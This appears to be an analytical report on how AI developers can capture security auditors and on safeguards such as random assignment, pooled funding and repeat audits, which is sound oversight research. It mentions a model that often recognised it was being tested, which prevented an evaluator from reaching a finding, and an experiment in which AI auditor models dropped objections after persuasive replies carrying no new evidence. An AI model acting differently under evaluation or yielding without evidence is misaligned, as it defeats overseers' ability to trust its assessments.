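Finally, the firm can help write the standard, which makes it unnecessary to pressure the auditor. Suppose the example developer sits on a committee that defines a "weight store" as a system serving the public product. An honest auditor who follows that definition will leave out the test servers. Developers have good reason to take part, since they know the technology best, but they also have an interest in what the standard omits. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic circulated. According to him, it would have barred states from requiring independent evaluations and undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin is campaigning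 for more pressure on AI companies, and Anthropic also publicly supported California's two auditor bills.

### Bias the auditor doesn't notice

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that these pressures do most of their damage without the auditor deciding to cheat, whereas economists usually describe them as a temptation that an honest auditor can resist. People who want a certain answer look harder at the evidence against it than at the evidence for it, then sincerely believe they weighed both fairly.

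Bazerman and colleagues think three features of auditing make this bias worse. Accounting rules are ambiguous, so there is usually a defensible reading that suits the client. Auditors are attached to their clients because they depend on them for business. And auditors approve or reject judgements that somebody else has already made, and people tend to be more lenient in approving a judgement than in making one.

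They also describe how the bias grows. Auditors know the client personally and may never meet the investors a bad audit would hurt. A dispute with the client has immediate consequences, while those of a missed fault are distant and uncertain. Small concessions then build up. If the auditors called the copying script a minor matter last year, they can't call it serious this year without admitting the earlier mistake.

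Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of this account in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. All participants received the same information about a company for sale, but those assigned to the seller valued it more highly than those assigned to the buyer. The gap remained when participants gave private estimates and could earn money for accuracy, so they seem to have believed their own biased figures. If so, telling auditors to be honest or threatening to punish lying will do little to correct those who sincerely believe their biased opinions.

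Laboratory experiments leave out many of a real auditor's working conditions, such as having colleagues who review the file. In an experimental auditing game, Ronald King (2002) found that strong ties to a group of fellow auditors could cancel an auditor's self-serving bias. AI security auditors have few such groups so far. They also work with more ambiguity than accountants, because no settled standard defines adequate protection of model weights.

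### The methods and their signs

A firm can use these pressures at every stage of an audit, often unintentionally. The table lists the methods in the order an auditor would encounter them.

| Method | Rule that stays intact | Sign in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion shopping | The developer may choose its auditor | A change of auditor soon after an unfavourable draft, or several auditors sounded out before each appointment |
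| Narrow scope | The auditor answers the agreed question correctly | A public claim wider than the question in the contract |
| Late or curated evidence | The developer hands over what the auditor asked for | Deliveries bunched near the end, and summaries or samples chosen by the firm in place of originals |
| Supervised interviews | The auditor speaks to staff | A list of interviewees drawn up by the firm, or a company lawyer in the attendance notes |
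| Deadline pressure | Illinois and California law set no minimum period | A launch date fixed before the audit began, and planned tests that nobody ran |
| Disputes over wording | The firm may correct errors of fact | A milder finding in the final draft, with no new evidence logged since the earlier one |
| Selective quotation | Every quoted word is accurate | An announcement that omits the type of opinion or doesn't link to the report |

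Each sign can have an innocent cause. A firm may change its auditor because the old one was expensive, and a finding may become milder because it was originally exaggerated. Suspicion is more justified when one audit shows several signs that all suggest the firm undermined it.

### Opinion shopping

A firm can get a favourable opinion by sounding out several auditors, even if all of them are honest and none lowers its standards. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers have a serious flaw, and each auditor would independently miss or excuse it 20% of the time. A flawed developer that sounds out k auditors has a 1 − 0.8ᵏ chance of finding at least one who would give a favourable opinion. In the table, flawed developers are assumed to publish nothing if they find no such auditor, and developers without a serious flaw are assumed always to get favourable opinions.

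| Auditors sounded out | Chance that a flawed developer finds a favourable one | Share of clean reports that concern a flawed developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 22% |

Shopping among auditors helps the firm less if they all use the same methods and would miss the same faults, and more if they learn that leniency wins contracts.

That happened at the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks packaged home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate how safe they were. A bank that disliked the rating it expected could go to a competitor. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a 2004 email in which a Standard & Poor's employee told colleagues about a meeting to discuss adjusting rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing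 deals". The subcommittee reported that the agencies later downgraded to junk over 90% of the top ratings they had given to subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

The emails are better evidence of capture than the downgrades, because they connect a change in the criteria to the fear of losing business. The agencies also used poor data and underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades alone don't prove capture.

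Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that concern for its reputation protects an auditor from this pressure. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. But the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000, and governments have been reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail. Scholl points out that a rating agency that refused to join the boom would have lost market share immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was about a decade away. He also warns that some customers of AI companies may not want strict audits. The buyer of a building doesn't want it to burn down, but much of the harm from a badly secured model could fall on people other than the buyer.

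The comparison with rating agencies is limited because they issued thousands of similar ratings, while AI security audits are rare and each one differs. With so few qualified auditors, a developer has less choice of auditor than a bank had of rating agency, and a change of auditor is easier to notice. But an AI auditor may have only three or four clients, so it would lose a larger share of its income if one left.

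### Narrow scope

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One of them covered Google's websites, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had passed an audit against a European standard by the accounting firm PwC.

The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in and described the network in *Operation Black Tulip* (2011). DigiNotar kept the servers that issued certificates in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, but people could reach them over the company's internal network. The servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. The public web servers ran outdated software, and Fox-IT found no antivirus protection on the servers it investigated.

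The example developer has a similar weak point, because its main store is well guarded but a route beside it is open. An auditor can confirm that a firm has the required procedures and a secure room without trying to get in over the network. The DigiNotar case shows how much a narrow audit can miss, but it is not evidence that DigiNotar steered its auditor, because the standard set much of the audit's scope.

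In AI audits, the developer often sets the scope. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators who test only then miss what happens during development, including the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. Apollo sells and seeks the kind of embedded work it recommends, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

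In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's work at OpenAI could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An assessor that openly describes its narrow scope, as Apollo has, is not captured. The harm comes when the firm or a careless reader applies the assessor's finding beyond that scope.

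### Late or curated evidence

The example developer can comply with a request for its access logs by delivering them on day 36 of a 40-day audit, which leaves the auditor almost no time to use them. It can also deliver on day 3 but choose which records to include. If the auditor asks for "examples of approved copies", the developer will pick ones that followed the procedure. If the auditor instead draws 40 entries from the full log, they may find the evening when an executive suspended the two-person rule.

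The privacy assessments of Facebook show how badly an audit can fail when the assessor relies on the firm's own account. A 2012 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance.

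In December 2015, well within that period, The Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data that a researcher had harvested from Facebook users. The redacted version of PwC's report that became public in 2018 did not mention this. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about it, so the omission could be due to selective evidence from Facebook, a poor assessment by PwC, or redaction.

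*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examines these documents and criticises the assessors for relying on statements by the company's management. The FTC seems to have seen the same weakness, because when it fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it required future assessors to gather and test evidence themselves and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. The example developer's auditor would make the same mistake by accepting a manager's inventory of the copies of the model's weights without checking it.

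OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But if OpenAI withheld data and cited security, Apollo would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason, since it couldn't see the data.

### Supervised interviews

An employee who knows a manager is listening will probably say only what the manager already knows, but the audit record will still show that the interview took place.

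OpenAI and its assessors have disclosed terms that allow such supervision, including Apollo's list of pre-approved employees. In an earlier exercise, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had access to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. These are ordinary security precautions, and the researchers still found several serious vulnerabilities. Nothing in the published account suggests that an escort changed what an employee told them.

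The best-documented cases of compromised audit interviews come from outside AI. Factory inspectors have long complained that managers coach workers before they talk to auditors, though coaching is hard to prove. Employees can also be as guarded alone with an auditor as they would be in front of a manager, if they believe that talking to an outsider could get them fired.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

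OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the team also named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the records of the attack. The security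 team saw that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

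CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. In their own posts, they distinguish the reason OpenAI gave from the one they believe. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. But he believed the company had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He thinks the three dismissed researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

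| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The former employees' account | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing of secrets | They mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | OpenAI has not published what they allegedly shared, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information |
| Use of Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | Some of them used disappearing messages with Greenblatt |
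| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI told her it was the reason. She says she had asked to lose the access and reported opening one sensitive email by mistake | She had access to the inbox |
| Contact with evaluators | The decisions did not punish anyone for raising concerns | OpenAI gave Korbak and Balesni this reason verbally | Korbak's job included contact with METR |

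Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether it punished contact with auditors, enforced a legitimate rule against leaks, or did some of both. The company had real secrets to protect, and its managers may have sound legal reasons for not discussing individual employees. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz acknowledges those reasons but finds the researchers more believable because of OpenAI's record. His suspicion is reasonable, but the record doesn't show what happened in this case.

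The effect on future audits depends less on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and Balesni wrote on X that they feared searches of their personal phones. These reports are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company, but the fear they describe would be a rational response to what OpenAI's employees had seen. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

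The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November. In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and why sharing it was a firing offence. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

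### Deadline pressure

A developer can put pressure on the auditor by announcing a launch date before the audit is finished. Suppose that three days before launch, the auditor in the example finds the copying script and needs two more weeks to trace it. She can ask for a delay that costs the developer millions, withhold her opinion, or decide that the script is probably harmless. She knows without being told that the developer would prefer the last option.

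Developers' own staff feel the same pressure. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. In Constantin's account, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This is third-hand evidence about the company's priorities, and no outside auditor was involved.

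An auditor can decline to give an assessment when it has too little time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a record of its past assessments, notes that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often recognised that it was being tested, so Apollo would have needed long further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. Apollo could have reported that its short tests had found nothing alarming, and many readers would have taken that as approval. Anthropic still released the model, on 5 February 2026, but could not claim Apollo's endorsement.

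### Disputes over wording

When the firm comments on a draft, it can weaken a finding without making it false. The example auditor might first write, "One engineer acting alone can copy the weights out of the test servers." The developer replies that the engineer has never done so, and the auditor changes the sentence to "An administrator could in some circumstances move files without a second approval." After another round of comments, it reads, "There is an opportunity to strengthen approvals on non-production systems." A customer would learn from the first version that the public claim is false, but would see no cause for concern in the last.

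Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on this stage of an audit, in which AI models played both the auditor and the audited party. One model made a decision that the evidence didn't quite justify, such as certifying a model that performed poorly for one group of customers. A second model audited the decision, read the first model's reply and gave a final verdict. The experiment covered 150 borderline cases involving purchasing, access permissions and public disclosures about models.

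In about 12% of the relevant cases, the auditor first objected, then changed its verdict to "compliant", sometimes with caveats, despite receiving no new evidence. None of the 25 cases in which the audited model could not reply ended in a false verdict of compliance. Telling the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence cut the rate from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures were concentrated in cases about public disclosure, especially those where the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited model could see the auditor's full reasoning, which let it address the exact point the auditor had left open.

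The experiment is small, and language models may back down for different reasons than people do. The models had no fees to lose and no friends at the firm, yet a well-aimed reply alone turned an objection into a caveat. Firms should still have a right of reply, because auditors do get facts wrong. But if a finding changes after the firm's comments, the record should show what new evidence changed it.

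### Selective quotation and silence

Once the report is final, the firm can choose which parts to quote, so it can leave out the most important finding even if every quote is accurate. In a survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it published excerpts from evaluators' pre-release work that both sides had agreed on or written. It had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Evaluators could publish freely about tests on the released model but needed approval to publish pre-release results.

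The monitoring exercise in the summer of 2026 produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad public summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. They disclosed this restriction, so readers know that the summary is incomplete but can't tell where. They also said they expected more openness in future.

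The firm can also publish nothing. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an annual bias audit and post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants, which the law also requires.

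The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if its tool plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and the employer largely decides for itself whether it does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

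The study also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group, and lawyers often treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with poor results decided that the law didn't apply to them and published no audit. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

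In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the New York City department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Illinois will make it harder for large AI developers to withhold a bad audit report, because every developer above the thresholds must publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that commissions a voluntary audit in California can still keep a bad report private. If a firm announced an audit and never mentioned it again, that is a sign it may have done so.

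### What comes from AI audits and what from other industries

The direct evidence from AI is about the conditions that make capture possible. Contracts, company statements and evaluators' disclosures show that developers have chosen assessors, limited their questions, selected the staff they may meet and controlled parts of what they publish. METR admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected how it drafted reports and contested redactions, which is the most direct evidence of influence on an evaluator's choices. Bauer-Kahan also described evaluators who feel they must be careful, but she named none of them and gave no example of a finding they had left out.

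No public document shows an AI evaluator changing its conclusion to please a developer, and several show evaluators acting independently. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6, METR publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report, and METR and Redwood reported serious faults in OpenAI's monitoring. These cases come from organisations that chose to disclose them. Outsiders would not know if an evaluator quietly dropped a finding, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that capture is rare.

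The evidence that capture has corrupted conclusions comes from outside AI security. In finance, opinion shopping and biased ratings of future employers are well documented. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when firms no longer choose and pay their environmental auditors. The DigiNotar and Facebook cases are weaker evidence because they show that firms can pass an assessment despite serious problems, but not that the auditor favored the client. The psychological experiments suggest that even conscientious people could be biased, but nobody has run them on AI security auditors.

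How much of this applies to AI depends on the auditor. METR and Apollo employ people who joined because they worry about dangerous AI, and who may care more about missing a fault than about losing a contract. Mandatory annual audits would bring in larger firms with more ordinary commercial motives, much more like the accountants and rating agencies in the older studies.

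## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for them

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed many ways to keep auditors independent, but few people have tested any of them. In the most informative test, four economists changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to study all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the existing rules.

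Under those rules, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollution in the wastewater and the chimney. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could ban a firm that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480), so some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

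The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

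Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the control plants, without warning the auditors. The figures below are approximate:

| Late in the second year | Existing rules | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

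The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the existing rules, auditors put 73% of chimney dust readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a report attracts little attention. Under the reform they still put 39% there, while repeat checks at the same plants found only 14% in that band.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform. So the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the reformed system.

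Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern reflects the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

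The size of the fall depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers put the cost of the reform at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call the benefit figure tentative.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report for one of the researchers' funders, also describes a second experiment, in which the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

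### What carries over to AI audits

The experiment is good evidence that auditors report differently when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays them. It also shows that a three-year limit and the threat of a ban may achieve little while the firm still does both. Illinois, too, lets the developer choose its auditor.

The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI security audits. Someone can measure a plant's wastewater again for a small sum and compare the two numbers. Repeating the example audit of the developer's claim about its model weights would take another 960 hours, and by then the developer might have moved the weights. Two competent auditors could also follow different leads and reach different conclusions, and no measurement would settle which was right. Individual tests are easier to repeat. A second auditor who had been told where to look could try to send a harmless file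 out through the test servers in an afternoon.

Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire if the formula rewards agreement between them. Suppose the first auditor finds the script that copies the weights to the test servers, and the second auditor misses it. The formula would cut the first auditor's fee for doing better work. In an AI audit, it would be safer to penalise an auditor only for missing a fault that somebody can demonstrate.

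The misconduct in security audits may also differ from the misconduct Duflo and colleagues studied. They present their results as a test of the theory that auditors can't stay impartial when they are close to a client, but an auditor who reports a reading without taking it knowingly fabricates it. A security auditor who sincerely decides that the test servers are a minor problem may respond less to a change in pay.

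The researchers had too few plants to test each of the four parts alone, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they had not randomised that change. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay without checks invites side payments, and auditors who are checked but not assigned still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't expect the full effect.

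### Assignment by a third party

If a regulator picks the auditor, the developer can't shop for a favourable opinion. In the earlier calculation, a flawed developer that approached five auditors had a 67% chance of finding one who would miss or excuse the flaw. With one assigned auditor, the chance is 20%. Assignment also removes the auditor's fear of losing next year's contract, provided the regulator ignores the developer's complaints when it makes the next assignment.

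An assigned auditor may know nothing about the developer's systems. In the example audit, the auditors spent 13 of their 40 days getting access and learning how the systems worked. Duflo and colleagues recommend that Gujarat's regulator reassign auditors at random every year, but suggest longer periods where an auditor needs a lot of work to learn about a client. A three-year assignment seems reasonable for an AI developer.

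A developer can still influence a random draw of auditors. It could disqualify its strictest potential auditor by offering it a small consulting contract, which would create a conflict of interest. It could also reject people on security grounds. The regulator should therefore rule on objections itself and ask any auditor that wants to stay in the pool to refuse other work from developers. The regulator also has to approve the question the audit will answer, because otherwise a randomly chosen auditor may spend 40 days examining only the main weight store.

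Assigning auditors at random protects less against capture when few auditors are eligible. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can audit a large developer, the developer can cultivate relationships with all of them.

### Pooled or public funding

If auditors are paid from a common fund, their income doesn't depend on satisfying the client. Even Anthropic favours this in the long term. A small levy could be enough. At 0.1%, a developer that earns $500 million a year, the Illinois threshold, would pay $500,000. If auditors charged $300 an hour, the example audit would cost $288,000, leaving $212,000 for repeat tests.

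Paying auditors from a fund does little to prevent capture if the developer still chooses the auditor. The auditor would still want to be chosen again, which is why Duflo and colleagues doubt that fixed pay would work unless auditors were also assigned to firms. Developers can also offer auditors access, jobs or a part in the next important evaluation. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, depends on developers for access.

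A flat fee worked in Gujarat because each audit involved roughly the same measurements. But a security auditor on a flat fee earns more per hour by ignoring an unexpected lead, such as the copying script, than by investigating it. The fund could instead pay for hours worked up to a limit, with a reserve for such leads.

Another weakness of voluntary pools is that a developer that dislikes a report can stop contributing. A compulsory levy prevents this, but gives the government control over the auditors' income. That could be a problem if the government is also a large customer of the developer.

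### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation forces a firm to change auditors after a fixed period, which limits the friendships and small concessions that build up. If the old auditor excused the copying script last year, a new one can call it a serious fault without having to admit a mistake of its own. The old auditor also has a reason to be careful, because it knows a successor will soon look at the same servers.

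False reports were common at the control plants in Gujarat, even though an auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years. Nobody tested the system without this limit, so it may have prevented even more false reports. But an auditor who had to leave one plant could still win work from others by being lenient. In the United States, Congress left compulsory rotation of financial auditors out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported it.

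Rotation also adds startup time. If a new team needs 13 days to start work and a returning team needs three, changing auditors every year takes 39 startup days over three years, compared with 19 for keeping the same team.

Cooling-off periods for people who change jobs reduce the risk that an auditor will go easy on a future employer. Brundage and colleagues want them for people who move from a developer to an audit firm and for those who move the other way. California adopted them only for people who move from a developer to an audit firm.

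A developer can get around a cooling-off period by promising a job that starts the day after it ends, or by hiring the auditor through a contractor. A long period may deter specialists who don't want to give up a year's salary at a developer. Paying auditors during the period would help, but it would make audits more expensive.

### Repeat audits

A repeat audit could expose an auditor who accepted curated evidence or softened a finding. Its deterrent effect depends on how often repeats happen, how well they work and what the auditor stands to lose. Suppose a lenient opinion is worth $1 million to the auditor in future fees, as in the earlier example. An auditor who cared only about money would be deterred if

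r × d × L > $1 million

where r is the chance of a repeat audit, d is the chance that it exposes the fault the auditor let pass, and L is the loss the auditor then suffers.

| Chance that the repeat exposes the fault | Loss needed if a fifth of audits have a repeat | Loss needed if half have one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5.6 million | $2.2 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $4 million |
| 20% | $25 million | $10 million |

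An auditor that earns $6 million a year and could lose its licence for two years has $12 million at stake. That would be enough in every case except the one in which repeat audits are rare and usually miss the fault. Pollution checks resemble the top row, but open-ended security audits may be closer to the bottom row.

If each audit takes 960 hours, repeating a fifth of them adds an average of 192 hours per audit. It takes less time to repeat only the tests behind the most important conclusions, using saved copies of the settings and logs in case the developer has changed something since. However, partial repeats miss anything the original auditor never looked for.

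Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the person under supervision reports it. A regulator could arrange for one executive at the example developer to put a dummy file as large as the weights on an unlisted server. If the auditor's search for copies missed the file, that would show the search was inadequate without any argument about the auditor's judgement. The executive could warn the auditor, so the regulator would have to choose the executive carefully.

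Repeat auditors need to be independent of the original auditors. If two firms take turns checking each other, each has a reason to be lenient. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings never competed for the same audits, but Duflo and colleagues still warn that the colleges might start to collude over a longer period.

### A body that oversees auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It would be particularly useful in disputes over wording, because its inspectors could compare drafts. If "one engineer can copy the weights" became "an opportunity to strengthen approvals" in a later draft, they could ask what evidence the auditor had received between the two. They could also count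 how many close calls an auditor had decided in the client's favour across several audits, a pattern that is difficult to see in one report.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that a permanent board should write audit standards, because AI systems change so quickly that a fixed standard can be out of date within a year. They also think that having many inconsistent standards leaves best practice unclear and undermines accountability, and that industry-led standards lack credibility. Their board would include developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public, and would issue guidance as new questions came up. They leave its founders to decide whether it should also accredit auditors or publish audit results.

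Some of Manheim and colleagues' recommendations would directly restrict a firm's influence. They want the confidentiality agreement between the auditor and the firm to be public, so that readers know what the auditor may not say. They recognise that auditors find it hard to insist on this when negotiating, which is a good reason for a board to require it of everyone. They also want auditors to report a serious fault even if the firm fixes it during the audit. Under that rule, the example developer could delete the copying script on day 30, but couldn't have the finding removed from the report.

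They prefer principles to fixed numerical limits, since firms tend to aim just inside a limit. A principle such as "account for every copy of the weights" would cover the test servers without naming them. But principles leave more room for interpretations that favor the firm, so the board would need to publish its rulings on difficult cases.

A board would need another layer of staff, drawn from the same small group of experts. Developers could capture the board instead of the auditor by supplying most of its technical members or its funding. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself solve capture, although open proceedings would make capture easier to track. Both proposals rest mainly on comparisons with other industries, and neither includes a test in AI.

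### Protected channels for staff

Employees can get around a narrow audit scope or a supervised interview if they can contact the auditor without the developer's permission. The engineer at the example developer could explain in one message what the auditor might otherwise take weeks to find. For this to work, the law would have to treat a report to the auditor like a report to the state, which Illinois law does not do. The auditor would also need a telephone line or messaging account that the developer can't monitor.

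The developer would bear some risk, since an employee could leak a secret unrelated to the audit or falsely accuse a rival. The law could limit protection to information that is relevant to the audit and goes only to named auditors, who would already have a duty of confidentiality.

Legal protection is weakest when only one person knows the fact. If the auditor suddenly asks about the test servers, managers will guess who talked, and they can find another reason to dismiss him. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish the real reason. Auditors could help hide the source by asking all staff the same questions. Manheim and colleagues recommend employee surveys as an audit tool, though mainly for learning about a company's safety culture.

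There seems to be no published trial of a channel for employees to contact the auditor at an AI developer. An auditor could at least report how many employees used one. If none of 2,000 employees did, either they had nothing to say or they didn't trust the channel.

### Reporting refused access to the regulator

In the model adequacy statement, the developer refused to provide the network settings of the test servers on day 19, and readers learned of this only after the audit had ended. If the auditor had to report a refusal to the regulator within, say, two days, the regulator could use its legal powers to intervene while there was still time to use the evidence. This duty would deal with withheld evidence, and with late evidence if it also covered requests left unanswered for five working days.

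The regulator might receive dozens of trivial complaints, and the developer might worry about another office holding details of its defences. A short entry with the date, the type of evidence and the developer's reason would be enough in most cases.

A developer could respond to a request with something useless, such as three months of logs as scanned pages, so the auditor should decide whether the request has been met. The duty only helps an auditor who wants to investigate, and a captured auditor may never make the awkward request. It therefore works best alongside assignment and repeat audits, which affect whether the auditor wants to investigate.

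The regulator also needs a penalty it is willing to use. In the Gujarat inspection experiment, inspectors found more violations, but there was no significant effect on pollution. A regulator that files each notice and waits for the annual report would risk the same result.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to develop methods of achieving them. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would buy this oversight.

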